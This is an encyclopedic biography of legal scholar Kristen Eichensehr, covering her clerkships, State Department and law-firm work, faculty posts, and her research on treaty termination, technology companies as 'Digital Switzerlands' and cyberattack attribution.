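# Kristen Eichensehr: legal career and research on foreign relations, cybersecurity and technology companies

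## Education, clerkships, government service and law practice, 2004 to 2014

Kristen Eichensehr is an American legal scholar who writes and teaches about foreign relations, national security, cybersecurity and international law. She is the Balthrop Cassidy Professor of Law at Harvard Law School, where she joined the faculty in July 2025.

Much of her work is on foreign relations law, the US law that determines who may conduct dealings with other countries (the president, Congress, the courts or the states) and how. International law, by contrast, governs what countries owe one another, such as whether the other parties to a treaty have grounds for complaint if the United States leaves it. In *Treaty Termination and the Separation of Powers*, Eichensehr (2013) proposed an answer to the foreign relations law question of whether the president needs anyone's permission at home to leave a treaty.

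### Who may end a treaty

The Constitution sets out how to make treaties but not how to end them. The president makes them "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", which requires the agreement of two thirds of the senators present. Many treaties allow a party to leave by giving notice, so someone in the US government must have the authority to give it. Justia's *Interpretation and Termination of Treaties as International Compacts*, a commentary on the Constitution, lists three defensible candidates: the president alone, because presidents claim a broad power over foreign relations; the president and the Senate, because they made the treaty together; and Congress as a whole, because a treaty has the force of a statute and repealing a statute takes Congress.

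In practice, presidents have often ended treaties on their own. When President Jimmy Carter decided in 1978 to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) without deciding who was right, and four of the nine justices called it a political question, meaning a dispute for the elected branches to settle. As Eichensehr notes, courts have since treated treaty termination as a political question. The Senate can hold hearings and issue reports, but it has no court ruling in its favour.

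She starts with the text of the Constitution. The Treaty Clause shares a sentence with the Appointments Clause, under which the president appoints ambassadors, judges and other senior officials, and both clauses use the same words about the Senate's advice and consent. The Supreme Court has said little about ending treaties but much about dismissing officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), it held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's agreement, even though the Senate had agreed to the appointment. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), it held that Congress could bar the president from dismissing a member of the Federal Trade Commission except for specified reasons, such as neglect of duty.

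Defenders of presidential power had already used the appointments cases to argue that Congress cannot limit the president's power to end treaties. Eichensehr agrees in part. Senators and scholars have often proposed requiring the Senate's consent before the president ends a treaty, and she thinks, by analogy with appointments, that this would be unconstitutional. But she argues that the same analogy permits a "for-cause" restriction, under which the president still makes the decision but may end the treaty only on certain grounds. The Senate would impose the restriction when the treaty is up for ratification, through a reservation, understanding or declaration (the formal conditions and statements that accompany ratification). A defence treaty, for example, might carry a condition that the president may withdraw only if another party has seriously breached it. Because the Senate would set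 the condition before ratification, a president who disliked it could decline to ratify the treaty.

A for-cause condition would make US treaties more reliable. The United States also makes international commitments through congressional-executive agreements, which need ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress instead of two thirds of the Senate. Scholars disagree about whether the two forms are interchangeable, but according to Eichensehr, both sides have pointed out that treaties are less reliable, because a president can end one alone, while ending a congressional-executive agreement takes action by both Congress and the president. A for-cause condition would narrow that gap and give foreign governments a little more basis for judging how long an American commitment will last.

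The argument is neat, but it depends on the analogy between ending a treaty and dismissing an official. Presidents claim the power to dismiss officials freely largely because they must control the people who carry out the law for them, and a treaty is not a subordinate. Since 2013, the Supreme Court has also cut back the limits on dismissal that the argument relies on. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down a for-cause protection for the head of a federal agency, which somewhat weakens the argument.

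A for-cause condition may also have little effect in practice if judges refuse to decide whether the president had cause. There is some reason to think they might not refuse. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) reports that the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith think courts would be considerably more likely to rule on a withdrawal if Congress had passed a law against it. Bradley also supports limits of the kind Eichensehr proposed, but he bases them on the history of what presidents and Congress have done. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, he treats termination as a power the president shares with Congress, and concludes that either a statute or a Senate reservation can restrict it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch its legal opinions, has taken the opposite view.

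Later writers have used her article as a source of options for Congress. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* cites it in a footnote for the idea that Congress can impose a for-cause limit. Her own proposal is slightly narrower, because it relies on a condition set by the Senate at ratification.

Congress has since used a different method to restrict withdrawal from one treaty. A 2023 law forbids the president to withdraw from the North Atlantic Treaty, the founding treaty of NATO, without either the Senate's advice and consent or an act of Congress (Congressional Research Service, *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal*, 2026). In her article, published ten years earlier, she argued that the Constitution does not allow a requirement of Senate consent before withdrawal, so her reasoning would seem to count against at least that part of the law. The alternative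 of an act of Congress raises a separate problem, which the appointments analogy does not obviously settle.

### Degrees, student editing and the Garland clerkship

Eichensehr published the treaty article while she was a practising lawyer, a year before her first faculty post. The main evidence for the decade before that post is a handful of official biographies from the law schools where she has taught. They give her posts and most of the dates, but not what she worked on from day to day.

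According to Harvard Law School's notice of her appointment, Eichensehr earned a bachelor's degree in government from Harvard in 2004, a Master of Philosophy in international relations from Cambridge in 2005, and a law degree (Juris Doctor) from Yale in 2008.

At Yale she held posts on two journals, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. She was executive editor at the Yale Law Journal, and she was also an articles editor for the Yale Journal of International Law, which covered the field she later specialized in. Students run most American law journals, choosing which articles to publish and editing professors' work, so student editors read a great deal of legal scholarship before writing much of their own.

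She then clerked for Judge Merrick Garland, later US attorney general, on the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to government agencies' decisions. Law clerks are usually recent graduates who work for a judge for about a year, researching cases and drafting memoranda and opinions.

The official biographies give no dates for Eichensehr's clerkship with Garland, but it almost certainly ran from 2008, when she graduated, to 2009, when she started at the State Department. Above the Law's *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch* (2010) already listed Garland as her earlier judge in April 2010, and there is no other obvious gap before then.

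Garland's clerks often went on to clerk at the Supreme Court. Denniston (2010), in *Premium in a Garland clerkship*, counted six of Garland's former clerks among the 39 due to start there for the 2010 term, while no other lower-court judge had more than three. Eichensehr was one of the six, but she spent a year in government before starting at the Court.

### The Legal Adviser's office, 2009 to 2010

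From 2009 to 2010 she was special assistant to the Legal Adviser, the State Department's chief lawyer, who advises on international law and foreign relations law. The president appoints the Legal Adviser, subject to Senate confirmation. The Legal Adviser ranks with an assistant secretary of state, reports directly to the secretary of state and, through the secretary, advises the president and the National Security Council.

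The State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser had about 265 full-time employees, 196 of them lawyers, according to the US government's answers for the Council of Europe's *The Office of the Legal Adviser of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2014). Some sections cover regions of the world and others cover subjects such as arms control, human rights or the law of the sea. The lawyers negotiate and interpret treaties, join delegations to international conferences and represent the United States before bodies such as the International Court of Justice. They also check that the department's plans comply with American law and the country's international obligations. Nearly 1,000 people apply for permanent posts each year and 13 to 15 succeed, according to the office's recruitment guide, the American Society of International Law's *Practicing Law in the Office of the Legal Adviser*.

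One section, Treaty Affairs, advises on how the president and Congress divide their powers over treaties, the subject of Eichensehr's 2013 article. She may well have encountered the issue during her year in the building, but nothing in the public record shows that she worked on it.

Harold Hongju Koh was Legal Adviser for most and probably all of Eichensehr's time at the State Department. He held the post from 26 June 2009 to 18 January 2013, according to the State Department's *Harold Hongju Koh*. If her clerkship with Garland ended in the summer of 2009, as clerkships usually do, she and Koh arrived at about the same time. Koh had also been dean of Yale Law School throughout her studies there, serving from 2004 to 2009 according to Just Security's *Harold Hongju Koh*. Ashley Deeks, later her colleague at Virginia and a frequent co-author, was also a State Department lawyer at the time.

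In *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018), Koh later disputed that presidents have a general power to end treaties. He argued that Congress should have a say even in leaving the Paris climate agreement, on which it had never held an up-or-down vote. His position would constrain presidents more than the proposal in Eichensehr's article, under which a president with good cause could still act alone.

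The duties of a special assistant in the office are less clear, because neither the answers to the Council of Europe nor the recruitment guide describes the job. In American government departments, a special assistant usually serves a senior official as a personal aide, preparing briefings, keeping track of papers and coordinating work across the sections. A staff lawyer would normally belong to one section and handle its subject. Eichensehr probably worked as an aide of this kind during her year there, but this is inferred from the general use of the title, not from any account of her duties.

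### The Supreme Court and Covington, 2010 to 2014

Eichensehr returned to clerking for the Supreme Court's 2010 term, which ran from October 2010 to the following summer. She divided the year between Sandra Day O'Connor, who had retired in 2006, and Sonia Sotomayor, who had joined the Court in 2009. She worked for both because a retired justice may keep a clerk, who often helps a sitting justice as well.

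O'Connor no longer heard Supreme Court cases, but she sat as a visiting judge on federal appeals courts. *Kristen E. Eichensehr*, part of the O'Connor Library's online archive, lists five opinions that O'Connor wrote during the clerkship, two for the Eleventh Circuit in July and October 2010 and three for the Fourth Circuit in December. Their names, which include *McWhite v. ACE American Insurance* and *Lauture v. Saint Agnes Hospital*, suggest routine appeals unrelated to treaties. The list does not show which opinions Eichensehr helped with, and there is no comparable list for her work with Sotomayor. Such details are unlikely to become public because clerks owe their judges confidentiality.

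In a remembrance for the University of Virginia School of Law's *Justice Sandra Day O'Connor Left Mark on UVA Law School*, Eichensehr recalled O'Connor saying that the wooden windmills on her family's ranch did not have to be beautiful but had to work. Eichensehr thought the same was true of O'Connor's decisions, and she admired them because she saw them as shaped more by concern for practical effects than by any rigid theory.

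From 2011 to 2014 she practised at Covington & Burling, a large law firm in Washington. According to Harvard Law School, she specialised in appellate litigation and international and national security law, and advised clients on cybersecurity and international transactions. Appellate litigation means arguing over whether a lower court got the law right, and two years of clerking is good training for it. Few binding federal rules on cybersecurity applied to business as a whole in those years, and the government's main framework for protecting critical infrastructure, published in February 2014, was voluntary. The official biographies name none of her clients or cases.

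By the end of her time at the firm, security work seems to have been the larger part of her practice. Her speaker's biography for a 2014 conference, Sched's *Kristen Eichensehr*, lists her as an associate whose practice centred on international and national security matters, including cybersecurity advice, and does not mention appeals. According to the biography, she had already written about domestic cybersecurity and about the international law that applies to cybersecurity, which was later the field of her first cyber-law articles as an academic.

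## Faculty posts, editorial work and advisory roles, 2014 to 2026

### UCLA, Virginia and Harvard

Eichensehr left Covington in 2014 for the law school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to Harvard Law School, she was a visiting assistant professor at UCLA until 2016 and an assistant professor from 2016 to 2020. A visiting assistant professorship is a temporary post, which American law schools often use to give practising lawyers time to write and teach before they compete for permanent jobs. Assistant professors do not yet have tenure, which gives strong protection against dismissal, but they can usually earn it.

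Eichensehr got tenure in 2020, when the University of Virginia School of Law hired her. She said at the time that she was drawn partly by the school's traditional strength in national security law. She also looked forward to working with Ashley Deeks and with Paul Stephan, a former counselor on international law at the State Department. At Virginia she held the David H. Ibbeken '71 Research Professorship, directed the law school's National Security Law Center, and was a faculty senior fellow at the Miller Center, the university's institute for the study of the presidency.

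She spent the 2024–25 academic year at Harvard as the Samuel Williston Visiting Professor and joined the faculty permanently on 1 July 2025. The notice of her appointment gives her title only as professor of law, but Harvard Law School's faculty page lists her present title as Balthrop Cassidy Professor of Law. That page is more reliable than the third-party biographies that still place her at Virginia.

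Virginia and Harvard emphasized different parts of her work when they introduced her. Virginia's dean, Risa Goluboff, singled out her knowledge of cybersecurity, and the school's announcement listed it first among her fields. Five years later, Harvard's dean, John Goldberg, praised her work on national security and foreign relations, and her attention to how state, national and international institutions affect one another. Such announcements are partly promotional, and each school may just have stressed what it wanted more of. Still, the change fits her publications over those years, which moved from cyberattacks towards investment screening and the role of US states in national security.

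When Virginia hired her, she was affiliated with two Stanford centres, one on international security and one on the internet and society. She had also been a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research institute at Stanford. Harvard's current pages list none of these affiliations.

### Just Security and the American Journal of International Law

Eichensehr was already on the editorial board of Just Security, an online law and policy journal, when Virginia hired her, and Harvard still lists the role. She also writes for the journal, which publishes short pieces on national security, often within days of the events they discuss, while a law review article can take a year or more to appear.

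Her work for the American Journal of International Law was more formal and much briefer. The American Society of International Law has published the quarterly journal since 1907. Eichensehr edited its section "Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law", which reports and analyses what the US government does in international law. The July 2022 issue lists her as one of three section editors, below the two editors in chief. The other two section editors handled court decisions and book reviews.

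She edited the section for seven issues, from January 2021 to July 2022. *CPUS*, Cambridge University Press's online collection of the section's items, also lists Jean Galbraith, who edited the section before her, and Jacob Katz Cogan, who edited it after her. Cogan's name is on the section in the October 2022 issue.

The journal credits her as editor, so it is unclear how much of each item she wrote, but other writers cite the section as her work. *President Trump Begins Second Term by Withdrawing the United States* (2025), a later item in the same section, cites her 2021 coverage of how President Biden had reversed some of Trump's first-term decisions. The section is useful partly because it keeps a running record that lawyers can consult years later.

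The section carried 25 items in 2021, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *Contemporary Practice of the United States Relating to International Law*, and three of them dealt with technology companies or cyberattacks. The January issue covered US action against TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps, over the security of users' data. President Trump had ordered bans on dealings with both in August 2020, and courts had blocked the bans. (State laws on TikTok, which Eichensehr later wrote about with Deeks, are a separate matter.)

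In April the section covered what government agencies and private companies had done to limit foreign interference in the 2020 election. The inclusion of companies is notable because the section officially covers the practice of the United States, and a social media company's decision to take down accounts is not a government act. The October issue covered the joint attribution of cyberattacks to China. Attribution means publicly naming the state or group responsible for a cyberattack. In July 2021 the United States and its allies had accused China of malicious activity that included a mass hack of Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Eichensehr had argued in an article the year before that international law should require governments to back such accusations with evidence.

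Three of the 18 items she edited in 2022 were also of this kind. One was on the release of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, after a deal with US prosecutors. The other two appeared in the April issue, one on efforts to curb the misuse of surveillance technology and one on ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Judging by their titles, roughly one in seven items was about technology. The others cover subjects including immigration, climate change and sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. All six items in her last issue concern Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

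A table of contents is weak evidence of what an editor cares about. The section covers the US government's actions, so events largely determine its contents, and any editor would have included the withdrawal from Afghanistan or the war in Ukraine. An editor has more choice over smaller subjects, such as whether to include an item on ransomware in a particular quarter, and Eichensehr's background may have influenced those choices. Cogan's first issue, by comparison, has items on illegal fishing, a global tax agreement and landmines, but none on technology companies or cyberattacks. Two of Eichensehr's seven issues also have no technology item, though, so a single issue proves little. The contents are better evidence of what she had to follow closely for a year and a half. That included a great deal about sanctions, part of the economic side of national security that she was starting to write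 about.

She also sits on the editorial board of the Journal of National Security Law & Policy, according to Harvard. The journal is peer-reviewed, unlike the student-run journals where she started as an editor.

### The State Department committee and the Restatement

Eichensehr, who worked in the Legal Adviser's office in 2009, is a member of the State Department's Advisory Committee on International Law. The committee gives the department outside views but has no decision-making power. It consists of former Legal Advisers and up to 30 people appointed by the Legal Adviser or a deputy, according to the State Department's *Notice of Renewal of the Advisory Committee on International Law Charter* (2020).

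The committee was still active in 2026. The State Department's *Advisory Committee on International Law* (2026) announced an open meeting for 12 February. The topics were artificial intelligence and commercial activity in space, according to PolicyRisk's *State Dept. Tackles AI and Space Law in Open Forum Fiasco* (2026), an automated summary. Eichensehr's membership does not show that she attended or what she thinks about either topic. The department had last renewed the committee's charter in a May 2024 notice. Such charters normally last two years, so it would have come up for renewal in spring 2026. Harvard Law School still listed her as a member in September 2026.

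She also advises on the Restatement (Fourth) of US foreign relations law, produced by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors. A Restatement sets out the law on a subject as rules with comments, so that judges and lawyers do not have to piece it together from hundreds of cases. Restatements do not bind courts, but courts often cite them. Foreign relations law has fewer decided cases than most subjects, partly because judges so often decline to rule, as they have on treaty termination. The drafters' own judgement probably matters more here than it would in a Restatement of contract law.

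The first volume of the American Law Institute's Fourth Restatement of foreign relations law covers treaties, jurisdiction and sovereign immunity (foreign governments' protection from lawsuits). In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt law professor to work on restatement of U.S. foreign relations law* (2012), Ingrid Wuerth, who worked on the immunity chapters, explained that the Institute had picked topics with important new developments where at least a general consensus on new language seemed possible. In January 2023 the Institute approved a second project, the one Eichensehr advises on. According to the Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, it will cover topics that the first volume left out and some that have emerged since the Third Restatement of 1987. If the Institute started with the topics most likely to win agreement, the second project presumably includes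 some of the harder ones.

Advisers comment on drafts written by scholars called reporters. The reporters here are Curtis Bradley, William Dodge and Oona Hathaway, who wrote an article with Eichensehr on international agreements in 2024. The participants also include Deeks, Harold Koh and Jack Goldsmith. The field is small, so people who disagree in articles also work together to agree on a text. Eichensehr's influence on the result is real but hard to trace, because a published Restatement does not show which adviser objected to which sentence. Even before publication, lawyers and judges may cite a draft as the Institute's current position once its members have approved it at an annual meeting.

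Her connection with the National Academies' Forum on Cyber Resilience is harder to date. The forum brings together senior people from technology, policy, national security and law to discuss the security of the country's computing, communications and critical infrastructure, and publishes summaries of its workshops (National Academies' *Forum on Cyber Resilience*). Harvard's faculty page and its September 2026 biography list her other outside roles but not the forum, so she may well have left.

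### The Last Lecture and the Harvard initiative

Each year Harvard's graduating law students invite professors to give them a final lecture. In 2026 they chose Eichensehr, Benjamin Sachs and Robert Sitkoff, according to Harvard Law School's *Last lectures* (2026). She had been on the permanent faculty for less than a year.

In her lecture on 7 April, Eichensehr advised students to expect surprises in their careers and to take breaks, and spent the rest of it defending law. Harvard Law School's *Eichensehr urges students to fight the good fights* (2026) reports that she told them much of international law was at serious risk of being "effectively overturned". She said that countries have always broken it, but that powerful ones, including the United States, have now stopped even trying to argue that they comply.

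She then described a disagreement with another legal scholar, unnamed in Harvard's account, who had argued that law has little bearing on the president's unilateral decision to use force in Iran. Eichensehr accepted that politics plays an enormous role in whether Congress, courts and other legal actors use their powers, but she thought it a mistake to conclude that the law is irrelevant. She argued that international law is weakly enforced, and that much of the enforcement it does have comes from argument about where the legal lines are. In her view, lawyers who call that argument empty shut it down, and so give critics of law what they want. She told the students that lawyers have a duty "to be the last, not the first, to give up on the law".

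These two points are in some tension, because lawyers have fewer legal justifications to argue over if powerful governments no longer bother to offer them. Her position is easier to defend as a comparison with the alternative. She said that the existing system, however imperfect, is better than the lawless world that came before it, and lawyers would do nothing to preserve that system if they stopped arguing.

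Five months later, on 9 September 2026, Harvard launched its National Security Law & Policy Initiative to work on the same problems, with Eichensehr as faculty director. The first year's theme is the separation of powers within the United States and Congress's role in national security, and the second year's is rebuilding an international legal order. Harvard Law School (2026) attributes the choice of themes to the long growth of presidential power, which raises questions about war powers, emergency powers and new technologies, including artificial intelligence, and to the declining influence of international institutions. Eichensehr said the initiative would produce "actionable reform proposals" and train students as future leaders.

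A grant from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation pays for the initiative, but the announcement does not include the amount. The first-year programme consists of a lecture by Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, scheduled for November 2026, and a conference on Congress in spring 2027. The first visiting fellow, Margaret Taylor, is also due in spring 2027. She was Legal Adviser from September 2024 to January 2025 and has been a senior lawyer for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

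Jane Harman, a former Democratic congresswoman who was the senior minority member of the House Intelligence Committee after the attacks of 11 September 2001, chairs the advisory board. The other members are Michael Chertoff, homeland security secretary under George W. Bush; Courtney Simmons Elwood, the CIA's general counsel in the first Trump administration; Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser; Michael Leiter; Matt Olsen; and Katherine Tai. Eichensehr told Harvard Magazine that one of the main goals was to bring together people with divergent views and build bipartisan consensus on some of the ways forward (*Harvard Law School Announces a New National Security Initiative*, 2026). The board includes members of both parties, but its Republican experience seems to come from the Bush years and Trump's first term. That could limit its influence, since any reform of Congress's role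 would need votes from Republicans now in office.

In the same interview, she used NATO to show how much had changed since 2001. NATO has invoked Article 5, its collective defence provision, only once, in support of the United States after the September 11 attacks. Now, she said, Congress has been so worried about a president leaving the alliance that it passed a provision under which "either the Senate or the full Congress has to consent" first. This 2023 law is in some tension with her article on treaty termination. Harvard Magazine does not report her saying whether she thinks the law is constitutional.

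## Research from foreign relations law to technology companies, 2015 to 2020

At UCLA, Eichensehr continued to write about how the US government divides its foreign relations powers. She also began to publish regularly on cybersecurity, on which she had advised clients at Covington, and she wrote about both subjects for several years. She first wrote about technology companies as part of her cybersecurity research, and in 2019 she published a long article devoted to them.

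### Foreign governments, courts and Congress

*The Cyber-Law of Nations* (2015) is about countries rather than technology companies. Early writers on the internet had claimed that cyberspace was beyond the reach of governments. A second group, including Jack Goldsmith and the law professor Tim Wu, replied that governments could and should regulate the people and equipment on their territory. Eichensehr, who later summarised this history in *Digital Switzerlands* (2019), belongs to a third group, which assumes that governments have power online and asks how countries should treat one another there. In the 2015 paper, she compared cyberspace with the high seas, outer space and Antarctica. She also examined a dispute over whether governments should run the internet alone or together with companies and civil society groups.

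*Foreign Sovereigns as Friends of the Court* (2016) examined how much weight the Supreme Court should give to amicus curiae ("friend of the court") briefs from foreign governments. Governments sometimes file these briefs in cases to which they are not parties, for example to explain their own law. The Court answered part of the question in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical* (2018), holding that American judges must give respectful consideration to a foreign government's account of its own law but need not accept it.

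A foreign government that files such a brief deals directly with American judges, although the president normally handles the country's relations with other governments. *Courts, Congress, and the Conduct of Foreign Relations* (2018) examined direct contacts with foreign governments by both courts and Congress. Eichensehr evaluates these contacts by whether the court or Congress has its own constitutional power to act and whether the act intrudes on a power that belongs to the president alone.

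In 2015, without consulting the White House, the Speaker of the House invited Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to address Congress. The framework would probably allow this, because Congress may gather views on matters it legislates about, and listening to a speech doesn't commit the United States to anything. The framework would not allow Congress to vote to recognise a foreign government, because the Supreme Court held in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) that only the president can do that. The article won the Mike Lewis Prize, an award for scholarship on national security law.

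### Companies doing the government's security work

By 2017, calls for government and business to work together on cybersecurity were widespread. Eichensehr (2017), in *Public-Private Cybersecurity*, argued that the United States already had such a system and had developed it without a plan. She identified four security tasks that companies shared with the government or had largely taken over. The government sometimes acted more like a customer than a regulator. The four tasks were disrupting criminals' networks of infected computers, fixing software flaws that spies and criminals could exploit, publicly accusing foreign states of hacking, and defending private networks against those states.

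Botnets, or networks of infected computers, show how close the two roles can get. Their operators remotely control thousands of other people's machines and use them for fraud, spam or attacks on websites. To shut down the Coreflood botnet, the US government filed a civil lawsuit and obtained a court order letting it take over the network's infrastructure. Microsoft similarly sues botnet operators, usually as "John Does" because nobody knows who they are, and argues that they have broken into protected computers and infringed its trademarks. If the judge agrees, Microsoft can take control of the botnet and in effect switch it off. The company and federal law enforcement worked together in two cases covered in the 2017 article, Citadel and ZeroAccess.

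When the government seizes something, it has to meet standards that lawyers call public law values, such as accountability, transparency and fair procedure. Freedom of information laws, for example, apply to federal agencies but not to Microsoft. In one botnet case in 2013, a court transferred internet domains to the company by default judgment because nobody appeared to argue the other side.

Other scholars had already argued that government contractors should meet public law standards, and some had extended the argument to companies that help the government informally. Eichensehr argued that the standards should depend on the task, so they would also apply to a company that fights cross-border crime or defends against foreign states, even if no official asked it to act. She also added privacy and security to the usual list of values.

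### Where the idea of Digital Switzerlands came from

Some of the companies that helped the police also took the government to court. In *Digital Switzerlands*, Eichensehr tried to explain when companies do this and whether it is good.

Eichensehr adapted the phrase "Digital Switzerlands" from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. In February 2017, he told the RSA Conference, a large security industry meeting, that technology companies needed to become "a trusted and neutral Digital Switzerland", protecting customers everywhere and helping no government attack them. Scott Charney, also of Microsoft, had made the comparison a year earlier, saying that when one country hacks another, Microsoft sees one customer attacking another. Google had reportedly used the phrase even earlier to claim that its search engine favoured no media company or advertiser. Eichensehr uses the plural because the companies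 act separately, like several neutral countries. She calls the companies' claim to be neutral "undoubtedly self-interested" but thinks it worth testing.

The claim has two parts. The first is parity, meaning that companies are the equals of governments rather than their subordinates. Some figures support this. Facebook had 1.47 billion daily users in 2018, more than the population of China, and Apple's revenue exceeded the Swiss government's. Companies also act in ways that resemble statecraft. In 2014 a group including Cisco and Microsoft exposed a spying operation that it tied to Chinese intelligence, and removed more than 43,000 installations of the spies' tools without involving law enforcement.

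But the companies have no territory and no police, and they must obey the courts of every country where they operate. Denmark had appointed an ambassador to the technology industry, but countries generally did not treat the companies as equals. The user numbers are also less impressive than they look because, as Eichensehr concedes, a company has much less power over a user than a state has over a citizen.

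Neutrality, the second part, means doing for the US government only what the company would do for any government. Apple used this argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple said that if it wrote the software for the US government, other governments would demand it too. Companies also have an obvious commercial motive for neutrality, since the United States accounted for only 37% of Apple's sales revenue in 2017 and 47% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

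Eichensehr doubts that the companies will be perfectly neutral while their headquarters are in the United States. She points out that neutrality can become complicity. Switzerland bought gold from Nazi Germany during the Second World War, which gave Germany foreign currency for its war economy. In her view, the social media companies made a comparable mistake when they failed to stop Russian agents from using their platforms during the 2016 US election.

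### From cooperation to resistance

Ten years earlier the companies had a reputation for giving in to foreign governments. Yahoo gave the Chinese government email records of two dissidents, who went to prison, and in February 2006 members of Congress berated Yahoo, Google, Microsoft and Cisco over their dealings with Beijing. Eichensehr dates the companies' first significant public challenge to a foreign government to January 2010, when Google announced that an attack from China had targeted the Gmail accounts of human rights activists and said it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. In 2012 Google began warning users when it thought state-backed hackers were targeting them, and Facebook, Yahoo and Microsoft followed in 2015.

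Technology companies resisted the US government mostly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. One early report suggested that the National Security Agency was taking data directly from the servers of nine internet companies, and the companies vehemently denied it. Google then asked the secret court that oversees such surveillance for permission to publish how many orders the company received. Other companies joined the dispute, and the government compromised in January 2014.

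The iPhone case came two years later and ended when the FBI paid a third party for a way into the phone. Microsoft fought a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland until Congress changed the law and made the case moot. Until then, the companies had mainly defined themselves by what they refused to do. Eichensehr treats Smith's speech as the tentative start of a new stage, in which the companies gave a positive account of their role.

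She explains the pattern with a triangle of governments, companies and users. A company will fight a government when it has a plausible legal argument and can credibly claim to be protecting users. It will "fold" when it thinks the government and the users are on the same side, and it usually takes a democratically made law as a sign that they are. So American companies remove material in Europe that would be legal in the United States, and they routinely hand over account data when they receive a valid court order.

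The model gives less guidance when users' interests are unclear. In 2017 Apple removed apps that let people in China get around censorship, and its chief executive, Tim Cook, argued that customers were better off if Apple stayed in the market. Eichensehr allows that this could be a reasonable judgement or a convenient excuse. Users' interests can also conflict. A French regulator ordered Google to remove certain search results worldwide under Europe's "right to be forgotten", which set Europeans' privacy against other people's access to information. Google fought the order, and the EU's Court of Justice largely sided with it in September 2019, a few months after the article came out.

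The triangle is partly a prediction and partly advice, and it is not always clear which. The published article says companies "will" resist under these conditions, but an earlier version, quoted on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars review recent work they like, says they "should". The companies also decide for themselves what users want, so almost any decision can be made to fit the model. Eichensehr treated their failure to act against Russian interference in 2016 as a flaw in how they had carried out the idea, not as evidence against the model.

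Legal scholarship of this kind can establish what the law is, the reasons for a rule and what happened in documented disputes, but not how often companies behave as described, because the lawsuits that reach the newspapers are a small and unusual sample of their dealings with governments. A footnote in the article reports that Google produced at least some data in response to about 65% of government requests in the second half of 2016, and that the law professor Jennifer Daskal put the range for American companies at roughly 50% to 75%. These figures suggest that the famous fights are exceptions, though they do not contradict the model, since many of the requests were probably routine police work. Testing the model would require a sample of ordinary requests and an independent measure of what users wanted.

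### Whether companies should have this role

Eichensehr cautiously argues that technology companies' power can serve users' interests. Like governments, companies have power over people's lives, since their software determines what users can see and how private their messages are. But they can also challenge governments when users cannot. Users often never learn that a government has secretly requested their data, and courts dismiss lawsuits from people who cannot show that the government targeted them. The company knows about the request because it received the order, and it can afford good lawyers. She borrows James Madison's argument that the federal and state governments protect people's rights by keeping each other in check.

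Unlike Madison's governments, the companies are not elected. Facebook let users vote on some policies in 2009 but soon stopped, after few took part. Users can leave a company far more easily than they can emigrate, but leaving every large technology company is harder. Someone who avoided both Apple's and Google's phone software would probably have to use a flip phone. Eichensehr concludes that the right to leave gives the companies some legitimacy as a counterweight to governments, but that they remain "fundamentally undemocratic".

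Her 2017 argument for public law values depended on companies performing public tasks, and refusing a government's demand for data is not obviously a public task. She therefore suggests basing the duties on a company's status. A company with significant power over individuals, and power comparable to a government's, would take on government-like responsibilities. She does not settle how much power is enough, which makes the test hard to apply.

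The measures Eichensehr has in mind include regular reports on government demands for data and a way to appeal when a company removes a post. She expects companies to adopt them mainly because of competition, industry custom and the threat of narrow laws. She favors general regulation less, because a government has little reason to write rules that help companies resist it and might instead use such rules to demand weaker encryption.

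The companies could also go back to cooperating with governments. They resist partly because it is good for business, and that could change if a terrorist attack made users more willing to accept surveillance. Governments can also penalize resistance, as Brazil did in 2016 when police arrested a Facebook executive over data the company had not handed over. Published reports and campaigners' annual scorecards make it easier to notice when companies stop resisting, but Eichensehr does not think they are enough to prevent it.

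She also saw a threat to neutrality in sales of artificial intelligence and other advanced technology to armed forces, because a company that sells to some armies and not others takes a side. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after employees protested, while Microsoft said it would keep selling to the US military. The passage anticipates her later work on companies as instruments of national security policy.

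Jotwell's reviewer does not think the article defends big technology companies as they are or implies that breaking them up would be dangerous, and the article mostly supports this view. Eichensehr leaves antitrust law and the companies' use of personal data to other writers. She sees a use for targeted laws, such as a bill to make companies disclose who buys political advertisements. She also warns that companies that think of themselves as Switzerlands may become better at resisting limits on their power over users.

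Still, the objection has some basis. She lists using competition law to break up companies among the ways governments might pressure them into obedience. A reader could fairly conclude that the companies are useful partly because of their size, and she leaves open whether smaller ones could do the same job.

The reviewer's claim that Eichensehr displaces individual freedom as the standard for judging governments and companies is less convincing. Her first test is whether individuals are better off, and she draws on Madison to argue that two powerful regulators can leave people freer than one.

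### Evidence for accusing a state of a cyberattack

Eichensehr first wrote about cyberattack attribution in her 2017 article. She said on a University of Virginia School of Law podcast that it had been "really striking" to find private companies accusing foreign intelligence services. In *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (2020), she examined what governments should have to show when they make such accusations.

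Under her proposal, a government that suffers a cyberattack could still say nothing. But if it publicly blamed another state, international law would require it to give enough evidence for others, including governments, companies and academic researchers, to cross-check or corroborate the claim. The 2014 hack of Sony Pictures shows why evidence matters. The FBI blamed North Korea in a press release with little evidence, and several security experts said they did not believe it. The FBI then revealed that the hackers had mistakenly exposed internet addresses used only by North Korea.

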